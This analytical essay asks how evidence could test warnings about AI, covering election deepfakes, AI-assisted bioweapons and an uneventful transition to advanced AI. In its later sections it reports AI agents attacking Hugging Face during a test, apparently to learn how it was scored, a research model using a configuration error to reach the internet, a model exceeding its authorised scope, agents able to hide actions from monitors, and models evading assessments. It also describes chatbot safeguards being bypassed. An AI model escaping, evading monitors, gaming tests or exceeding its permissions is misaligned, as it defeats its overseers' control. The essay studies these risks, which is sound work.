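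Campaigns have started using generative AI chatbots to talk with voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that these chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the candidate doesn't endorse.

### Old warning, new warning

The later evidence supports the 2024 warning that deepfakes would appear in large numbers, although anyone who expected this in 2024 was wrong about the date. It gives little support to the claim that deepfakes would decide elections. That claim has now failed to come true in two American campaigns, even though some of the main tools had weaker safeguards during the second.

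The warning about persuasive chatbots is separate from the one about fake videos. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is good evidence that AI can change opinions in conversation, but not that people who feared fake videos in 2024 were right. The same applies to the concern that deepfakes let politicians dismiss real recordings as fake, and to the Alan Turing Institute's report on AI disinformation after terrorist attacks and other crises, described by Horton (2026) in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*. These harms could be serious even if no deepfake ever changes an election result, so they need their own forecasts and measurements.

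One dated claim about deception comes from the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser. He told the US broadcaster NPR, in a story republished by KPBS, that AI advertisements will be as good as any others by 2028, and that "you will not be able to tell the difference". Researchers could test this by showing voters a mixture of AI and other advertisements and asking which are which. They would need a separate experiment to find out whether the advertisements change anyone's vote.

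## Trials, model tests and incident records: the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks

Researchers could count election deepfakes because people made many of them. A more serious warning is that AI will help someone kill or injure people on a large scale, and it usually concerns biological weapons. If no such attack has happened, researchers have no cases to compare across years or countries, so they have to look for evidence in the steps an attacker would need to complete.

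### Whether the absence still holds

An attack counts as AI-enabled here only if AI gave the attacker help that made a difference. As of mid-November 2026, nobody appeared to have publicly identified such an attack with mass casualties. In a statement on 18 November, Senator Maggie Hassan said that unless Congress acts, a major attack planned with AI is a matter of "when – not if" (MeriTalk, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, 2026). She was arguing for new laws and would almost certainly have mentioned such an attack if she had known of one, though this is only indirect evidence.

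An attack can also go unrecognised. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an online forum post, describes how the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984. More than 700 people fell ill, but health officials at first blamed restaurant staff, and about a year passed before investigators learned that the contamination was deliberate. To recognise an attack as AI-enabled, investigators would also need to find out what the attacker had asked a chatbot.

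### Six explanations

There are six main explanations for the absence, and each would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards stopped attackers | Blocked users who had the intent and the means, or more harm from models without safeguards |
| Models help too little | Trials in which people with AI do no better than people without it |
| The physical work is difficult | Trials in which most people fail even with AI and the right materials |
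| Controls on materials work | Plotters who had a plan but could not get supplies |
| Few people want to attack | Few plots of any kind, with or without AI |
| Too little time has passed | Dangerous models that are newer than the time an attack takes to prepare |

The warning about AI was self-defeating only if safeguards explain the absence of attacks. Controls on materials are also precautions, but governments restricted dangerous pathogens long before chatbots existed. If the models are too weak, the work too difficult or the attackers too few, people have overestimated the threat, at least so far. If too little time has passed, the harm may still come.

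Several explanations for the absence of attacks can be true together, because an attacker has to get past every barrier. Suppose two people a year set out to make a biological weapon. Each has a 10% chance of getting usable instructions, a 10% chance of obtaining the materials and a 10% chance of managing the laboratory work. One attempt in a thousand succeeds, so there is one attack every 500 years on average. If AI then gives everyone usable instructions, the average becomes one every 50 years. Attacks are then ten times as frequent, but the chance of three years without one falls only from 99.4% to 94.2%.

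This example treats the barriers as independent, but a trained biologist may get past all of them, and AI might help with more than the instructions.

### How little three quiet years prove

If attacks occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of no attack in *t* years is

e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>.

Suppose that before AI there was one attack of the relevant kind every 20 years, so λ is 0.05 per year. The probability of three years without an attack is e<sup>−0.15</sup>, or about 86%. If AI tripled the rate, it would be e<sup>−0.45</sup>, or about 64%. Three years without an attack therefore favour "no change" over "tripled" by only 0.86 / 0.64, or about 1.35 to 1. By Bayes' rule, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be 43% sure that AI tripled the rate.

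Larger increases are easier to exclude:

| Effect of AI on the rate | Chance of three quiet years | Odds in favour of "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | – |
| Doubles it | 74% | 1.16 to 1 |
| Triples it | 64% | 1.35 to 1 |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 22% | 3.9 to 1 |
| Multiplies it by 30 | 1% | 77 to 1 |

The record is therefore strong evidence against the expectation that chatbots would cause several attacks a year, but almost no evidence against the expectation that the risk would double or triple. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 against a tripled rate would take about 23 years without an attack, by which time the technology would have changed completely. A single attack would be more informative than the absence of attacks has been, because at least one attack in three years is 2.6 times as likely if the rate has tripled as if it has stayed the same.

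The starting rate is uncertain because it depends on which attacks one counts. The Oregon poisoning killed nobody, while the nerve agent that the Aum Shinrikyo cult released on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 13 people and injured thousands. Quiet years are even less informative if the starting rate is lower or the period of danger is shorter. If models became useful to attackers only in the past year, just one quiet year counts, and the odds against a tripled rate are 1.1 to 1. The record also provides no evidence about whether AI would make the next attack deadlier.

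Three years without an attack can't show which of the two main sides in this dispute is right either. The chance of three such years is 86% both if AI adds no danger and if AI would have tripled the rate of attacks but safeguards completely prevented the increase. Any evidence about safeguards therefore has to come from elsewhere.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best single piece of evidence comes from an experiment run with safeguards off. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

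Seventy-seven people, chosen at random, could use the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, but no training beyond safety and a short course on using AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

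The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

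Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

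The participants' experience helps explain the weak effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, errors that a novice may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

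The trial was too small for so difficult a task. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the success rate they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and superforecasters surveyed for a companion study had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. They overestimated how many people would finish, but the trial doesn't refute their view of AI's effect, because the ratio they expected, 2.25, is within the interval.

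The trial supports two of the six explanations. The physical work is hard for novices, since about 94% of participants failed even though they were given the materials, and AI appears to have helped them only modestly. But nine novices did finish, more than half of them without AI, so the work is not impossible. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, so the trial can't show how much difficulty those steps add.

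The results also limit how much credit safeguards deserve. In the combined model, AI multiplied novices' success on the three core tasks together by an estimated 1.32. If that is right, safeguards that denied novices all help from these AI models would have prevented 24% of their successes (1 − 1/1.32). At the top of the range, 2.35, they would have prevented 57%. Few novices are likely to have been trying, so safeguards on models from mid-2025 probably stopped very few attacks by such people, and perhaps none.

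That conclusion is about untrained people using models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer systems make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences and people are becoming better at using AI. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

A new trial could measure the effect of safeguards by comparing three groups: one with only the internet, one with AI as the public gets it, and one with the same AI without safeguards. The difference between the two AI groups would measure how much the safeguards reduce novices' success. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6% to 12%, the organisers would need about 350 people in each group. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce the number of people needed.

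### What developers found in their own tests

Developers were more worried than these results might suggest. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter biological safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. Hong and colleagues later found that models of that generation helped novices little, but the companies could not have known this beforehand. It would be outcome bias to call their precautions foolish because of the trial's result.

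The companies' concern has since extended from novices to experts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests of its 2025 models clearly showed that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says the evidence for its current models is "no longer certain", so it released its recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses.

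This is again only a failure to rule something out, but it means nobody can extend the reassuring result for novices in 2025 to experts in 2026. A trained virologist can spot a wrong DNA sequence and already has the manual skills the participants lacked.

Testing products separately may also miss some of the danger. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI agents combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that are not apparent when developers test each alone.

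Outside experts have been more alarmed than the companies. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation in which biosecurity specialists described detailed and dangerous answers from several chatbots. One of them, David Relman of Stanford University, had tested a model for its developer and thought the safeguards the developer then added were insufficient. The companies replied that the answers contained public information and did not enable real harm. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* also cites a 2025 report by the research institute RAND, which concluded that models from 2024 could already "meaningfully contribute" to weapons development.

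These claims are compatible with the trial. Specialists who read transcripts can judge whether an answer is accurate, but only an experiment can show whether a novice could use it. The trial suggests that in 2025 there was a wide gap, at least for beginners, between getting a good answer and completing the task.

The companies make most of these judgments about their own products, and they decide what to test, where to set the threshold and how much to publish. A developer has a commercial reason to find a model safe enough to sell, but describing it as dangerously capable can also attract attention and investors. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main analysis before they knew who had used AI, which makes it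 harder to shape the result.

### Whether safeguards hold

Safeguards can explain the absence of attacks only if they stop people who are determined to get an answer. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. The investigators asked for help with violent attacks, none of them biological. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted, but the investigators got past them in every case within 12 hours.

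GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, but it had no comparison group. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether AI was any better than an ordinary internet search, and that GAO said measuring this was outside its remit. Some answers also contained errors, such as inaccurate maps. The tests are therefore good evidence that safeguards can fail, but they do little to establish that the failures matter. OpenAI later repeated many of the requests with its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals, but nobody outside the company has checked this.

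Safeguards that a determined person can evade may still discourage someone less determined, or slow them down long enough for somebody to notice. In the GAO tests, though, only one company suspended an investigator's account, and that was after the testing had ended.

People can run open-weight models without these safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models. If that was still true by the summer of 2026, people could then run one about as capable as the models in the laboratory trial. If refusals by closed models had been the main thing stopping attackers, some should have switched to open-weight ones. No known mass-casualty attack has followed, which counts somewhat against the safeguards explanation.

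The comparison is imperfect, mainly because it has lasted only months. Open-weight models may also be further behind in biology than in general ability, since developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and companies that rent out access to them may add their own filters. Nobody monitors what people ask a model on their own computer, so failed attempts leave fewer records than they do with ChatGPT or Claude. The comparison will become more informative once an open-weight model matches the closed models that worry developers most, which may not have happened yet.

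### Misuse reports as early signs

If AI were making biological attacks easier, developers might see suspicious requests before anyone saw an attack. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases from the previous months in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support weapons development. It says the scientists may have had legitimate aims. It separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

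A classifier blocked a request to Claude for help with a grant application about altering a virus. Anthropic then discovered that the request came through a reseller that served dozens of life scientists and sent whatever Claude refused to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The block stopped Claude from helping, but it may have changed only which model the scientists used.

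In the other case, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers prevented the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models for the work. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model would have given. This is the clearest sign that a safeguard reduced the help an expert received, although the estimate is Anthropic's own and the researcher may have had no harmful purpose.

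The classifiers largely did not block the remaining cases. They are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, while these scientists were working on new drugs and toxins or on ways to weaken a virus. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate and chose to be cautious. Its headline makes the cases sound more like foiled plots than Anthropic's account does. Anthropic writes that the cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats" that Claude is helping to create.

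By contrast, the same Anthropic report describes individuals using Claude to run hacking campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. One criminal broke into a software company and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. Claude also had safeguards against this kind of misuse, but they did not prevent it.

AI greatly helped criminals with hacking, which requires no laboratory or controlled materials and attracts many people who want the proceeds. That fits the view that physical difficulty, material controls and a shortage of would-be attackers have done more than safeguards to prevent mass-casualty attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because developers guard biology more strictly than ordinary programming, and a program that can't reliably distinguish hacking from legitimate security work will let more hacking through.

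There is little evidence about controls on materials. Some companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, but the physician Céline Gounder (2026, in *Anthropic report*) points to gaps in that screening and criticises weak federal rules for risky research. These gaps make it less likely that the controls alone explain the absence of attacks. Nobody has published a count of plotters who had a workable plan and failed only because a supplier turned them away.

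Some people want to poison others whether or not they have AI. K99.1 FM's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026) reports a federal indictment and mentions no AI. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* describes a lawsuit alleging that a woman used the chatbot to plan a poisoning. Prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. Neither case shows that AI is increasing the number of attacks.

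Two bombings in 2025 are closer to the warning. In January, an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel injured seven people, and police said the man behind it had used ChatGPT while planning it. In May, a bombing at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs injured four people, and investigators said the bomber had consulted an AI chat program. These cases show that attackers use AI, but not that they needed it, since people carried out bombings for more than a century before chatbots existed. A growing share of attackers will have used AI because a growing share of everyone does, so to find a trend, researchers would have to compare the total number and severity of attacks before and after chatbots became common.

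Users whom companies have already blocked could provide better evidence. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI suspended people who had asked ChatGPT about making and spreading biological weapons but did not report them to US police, which American law did not require. Some of these people were probably curious and a few may have been dangerous, but nobody followed them up, so nobody knows how many had the intent, skills and supplies to continue. Investigators could find out for a sample of the most serious cases, with a court's approval to protect the innocent. If almost none had the means to hurt anyone, the safeguards averted little. If several had begun collecting materials and stopped when the chatbot refused, that would be the first direct evidence that the warning was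 self-defeating.

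## Arguments about an uneventful transition to advanced AI

Suppose AI comes to do most of the work that now requires professional training, such as programming, accounting and medical diagnosis, and no catastrophe follows. People who called the warnings hysterical would probably claim to have been right, and so would people who had spent those years trying to make AI safe. Since both sides could cite the same outcome, it helps to establish beforehand what each expects.

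A catastrophe here means an event that kills millions of people or permanently takes control of the future away from them. Because of the second part of this definition, a peaceful handover of authority to AI could be an uneventful transition to some people and a catastrophe to others, even if nobody was hurt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

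### Ordinary institutions suffice

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI with methods engineers already use. These include auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use, giving it only the access it needs, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect companies to adopt such methods mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Regulators would handle cases where that incentive is too weak.

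Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

In slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that AI's effects will unfold over decades, and that on catastrophic risks "we have work to do but we're on track." But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, he and Kapoor write that they don't expect a smooth transition "by default". They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This could mean helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that governments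 have done little of this so far, and warn that without it governments will be forced into harsher measures.

An uneventful transition would vindicate Narayanan and Kapoor only if ordinary measures, such as audits and resilience, had produced it. If governments had licensed every powerful model and banned open-weight ones, the quiet outcome would not show that ordinary measures would have been enough. The boundary between ordinary and stronger measures isn't sharp, because Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory audits, and so do people who are much more worried about AI. The two sides should agree now on which measures count as ordinary.

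Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions without waiting for the transition, and there is already some evidence against the second. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected in advance to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly and the sums are small. The objection is fair here, since people could give away at most £1, but Narayanan and Kapoor should say how large a sacrifice would count against their prediction.

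The LessWrong post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Its author thinks the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend may be right for the wrong reasons. An uneventful transition could then support their advice without supporting their account of what AI is.

### Safety work decides the outcome

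Amodei states most clearly the view that would credit safety work for an uneventful transition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

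A catastrophe at a company that had followed all his advice would count against this view, as would a long record of careless developers having no more trouble than careful ones. He makes another claim that nobody can check directly, that a company like Anthropic can make the industry safer than it would otherwise be. He expects rivals to copy good practices to attract staff and customers, but he also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Working out the net effect would require knowing what the industry would have looked like without Anthropic.

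In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" and says that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable. If he is right, those warnings may have made people less willing to respond to later ones.

### Catastrophe on the present course

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone. They want governments to stop its development.

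Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still alive and in control years later. AI that does most skilled work might not be a superintelligence, because a system can replace most accountants and programmers without being far more capable than people at everything. If development stopped at that point, because of a treaty or technical limits, Yudkowsky and Soares would not have been wrong.

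That test would come too late to be useful, so it makes sense to examine the steps in their reasoning. One step is that a sufficiently powerful AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly. A comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post about Amodei's January essay, complains that Amodei treats this as a hidden assumption when it is a carefully argued conclusion. Either way, researchers can investigate it by measuring whether models become more single-minded as they become more capable.

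### The alarm is exaggerated

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls talk of an existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact". In his CSIS essay *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he treats such talk as the latest in a series of panics that proved wrong. His examples include forecasts of famine and overpopulation from the 1960s and 1970s, and a pundit's 2019 claim that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time. Lewis puts the toll of COVID-19 at 7 million over three years. He expects automation to create more jobs than it destroys, as it has before, and thinks the norms people have written for responsible AI are unnecessary at best.

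Lewis's list is weaker than it looks because he doesn't ask whether anybody responded to the warnings. Indian officials adopted high-yield wheat in the 1960s partly because they feared famine. Seven million is the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries reported, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, despite lockdowns and vaccines. Lewis does accept that nuclear war was a real existential threat and that countries reduced the risk by dismantling their arsenals.

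He names no observation that would change his mind about AI. But if he is right that special precautions are unnecessary, developers who skip them should do no more damage than those who take them.

### What a quiet outcome would settle

The four positions predict different things:

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary institutions suffice | Audits, markets and normal regulation keep AI under control | A catastrophe despite these measures, or careless developers who prosper |
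| Safety work decides the outcome | Careful development makes the risks very small | A catastrophe at a careful developer, or no difference between careful and careless ones |
| Catastrophe on the present course | Superintelligence built with present methods kills everyone | Such a system exists for years and people remain in control |
| The alarm is exaggerated | No catastrophe, with or without special precautions | Serious harm where developers skipped the precautions |

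Suppose an observer thinks the four positions equally likely, and puts the chance of an uneventful transition at 95%, 80%, 5% and 99% under them, in the order of the table. If somebody builds superintelligence with present methods and the transition is uneventful, Bayes' rule changes her probabilities for the positions from 25% each to about 34%, 29%, 2% and 35%. The outcome nearly rules out the position of Yudkowsky and Soares but does little to distinguish the other three. If governments had stopped development first, a quiet outcome would not be strong evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares either, because it would be likely under all four positions.

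### The incidents and pauses of 2026

All sides can cite events from 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

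In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Later that month one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

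At the end of November, Anthropic put off pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January at the earliest. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes another measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during the pre-training delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. On the same day that Anthropic acted, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

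### How both sides can use them

Amodei acknowledges that the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary technologies become safer through failures that hurt nobody and make a company improve its security.

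The period covered by Amodei's warning ends between March and September 2027. If no such botnet has appeared by then, Lewis can count the warning among his list of panics, and Amodei can say that the pauses and repairs prevented the botnet. But Amodei wrote about what a swarm might be able to do, not what would happen, so evaluators could test the warning by letting agents attack a sealed copy of a large network. If the most capable agents of September 2027 fail badly, and the pauses were too short to explain the failure, then the warning set the date too early.

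The September pause can also support either side. OpenAI used it to test whether AI agents could break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. One reader will conclude that the defences had many weaknesses, and another that the monitoring worked and less than two weeks was enough for the repairs.

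The public will never see what the shelved version of GPT-6.1 Astra would have done. If OpenAI releases a corrected version and nothing bad happens, critics can say the original would have been harmless too. The internal tests are the only direct evidence about the original, and OpenAI would have to publish them, or let outsiders repeat them, before anyone else could judge.

Anthropic's delay will be the hardest to assess. Amodei says that no security incident prompted it, so it wasn't meant to correct a particular failure. If the next model behaves well, Anthropic can credit the extra weeks, and a sceptic can say they made no difference. The headline of EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the slowdown is a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Knowing the answer would help us judge the companies' motives but not the danger, since a company can prevent a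 harm for selfish reasons or sincerely guard against one that didn't exist. Similarly, OpenAI's statement that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" is some evidence that the company was sincere, but not that the pause was necessary.

### Training a model with and without a safety method

Researchers could distinguish between the positions by training two copies of a model that differ only in one safety method, then giving both the same opportunities to misbehave in a sealed environment. Suppose each copy attempts 1,000 long tasks. If the copy without the method escapes 80 times and the copy with it escapes 8 times, the method has cut escapes by 90%. This avoids the main difficulty with an uneventful outcome, because the experimenter can observe what happens without the safety method.

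If even the untreated copy almost never misbehaved, the method could not have prevented much, which is what Lewis would expect. A large gap in misbehaviour between the copies, as in the example, would support Amodei's position. If the method made little difference, or only taught the model to hide its misbehaviour, Yudkowsky and Soares would have more reason for their pessimism.

The experiment's main weakness is that a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's concern that powerful models may evade assessments. Researchers can make tests resemble real work. They can also try to examine what happens inside the model, but methods for this remain limited.

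Training a frontier model twice is also very expensive, so most comparisons will use smaller models or only the last stages of training. The result covers only one method, because both copies keep their developer's other safeguards. To convert 72 fewer escapes in testing into a number of averted disasters, someone would have to estimate how often an escaped model would do serious harm.

### From today's models to later ones

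Even a perfect experiment would only test today's models. Amodei calls these models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. He also says pausing AI in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of that time to solve later problems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But if the models of 2023 were too simple to tell researchers much about those of 2026, today's may also be too simple to tell them much about superintelligence.

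Zvi Mowshowitz takes roughly this view. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he calls Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". He already expects systems like today's not to cause a disaster, so more years without one would not change his mind.

Success may not carry over to later generations of models. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, so a safety method that depends on monitoring could become less effective with each generation.

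Researchers could measure this by testing the same method on several generations. Suppose it fails to stop 5% of escape attempts in one generation, 10% in the next and 20% in the third. The failure rate has doubled each time, so a forecaster might expect 40% in the fourth. If the rate had stayed at 5%, she could be fairly confident about the next generation.

She should be less confident about models several generations later. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the trend to break when a system becomes able to defeat its overseers, and a steady record up to that point would look the same whether or not the break was coming. A safety method's success today is therefore good evidence that it will work on the next model, but much weaker evidence that it will work on superintelligence.

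### Developers who skip precautions

Comparing careful and careless developers would test three of the positions at once. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving companies, and believe that poor safety caused some of the failures. But four companies are a small sample, and Waymo may have been both safer and more successful because it had better engineers or more money. Cruise also fell behind partly because a regulator revoked its licence, so the example is evidence for markets and regulation together, not for markets alone.

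The number of reported incidents would be a misleading way to compare AI developers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a broad review of what its models had done. A developer that never looked for such activity would have nothing to report and would appear to have a perfect record. For a fair comparison, outside evaluators would have to search every company's logs in the same way.

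Careless developers may also have less capable models, which can do less damage even if they behave badly. Like the countries that did little about Y2K, these developers may benefit from other people's precautions, since Amodei wants competitors to copy Anthropic's safety techniques.

The comparison is least useful for the worst harms. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a reckless company's eventual failure is little consolation if the company "might take down civilization with it". They think only a company with enormous power could do this, and they recommend preventing such concentrations of power. Amodei and Yudkowsky would say that a single escaped system might be enough.

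### Near misses

Near misses can show how many barriers stood between a failure and serious harm. The July attack and the September escape are especially useful as evidence of what AI systems will do unprompted, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or the research model to get onto the internet. A dangerous system needs both the ability and the inclination to cause harm, and OpenAI's later exercise, in which it had agents try to break out, is evidence only of ability.

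A good record of a near miss would include what the system did, which safeguards failed, which one stopped it, and what it could have done if that one had failed too. Without the last two, readers who learn that the damage was minimal can't tell whether several safeguards remained or none.

The companies currently hold most of these records. In October METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees. These evaluators could keep a record independent of the company's own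 account.

Counts of near misses have the same weakness as other incident counts, so near misses per 1,000 monitored tasks would be a better measure, as long as the tasks and monitoring stay similar.

### Forecasts registered now

Both sides could also write down what they expect before the next results arrive. Before Anthropic starts pre-training in January, for example, Amodei and his critics could each forecast how often the finished model will exceed its permissions in the embedded evaluators' tests, and how often a version without the latest safety training would do so. Scorers could then score the two predictions separately, as with the engineer and the sceptic who disagreed about the dam.

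Pauses make forecasts with dates, such as those in AI 2027, hard to score, because anyone whose forecast fails can blame the slowdown. Tying forecasts to a level of capability instead would help. OpenAI plans to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, which it considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Someone could forecast that once a model reaches a given perplexity, it will try to get around a restriction in at least 5% of long tasks. If a pause delayed that model, the forecast could still be scored later.

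Perplexity is an imperfect measure of this. Two models that predict text equally well can differ in how dangerous they are, because of later training or the tools they can use. Scores from different companies are comparable only if the companies test on the same text in the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting needs no such adjustment. An organiser could enter AI systems and teams of trained people in the same election-forecasting tournament, and no safety policy would prevent the questions from resolving. If the AI systems won clearly, that would weaken one reason to expect ordinary control to suffice, though the transition might still be uneventful.

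Yudkowsky and Soares would find it harder to register a forecast, because they don't think early signs have to appear. They could still say whether they expect escape attempts to become more frequent or more competent as models improve. If observed attempts became rarer instead, that would count against their reasoning, unless the models had learned to conceal them. Evaluators would need much better ways of seeing inside a model to tell whether it was hiding attempts.
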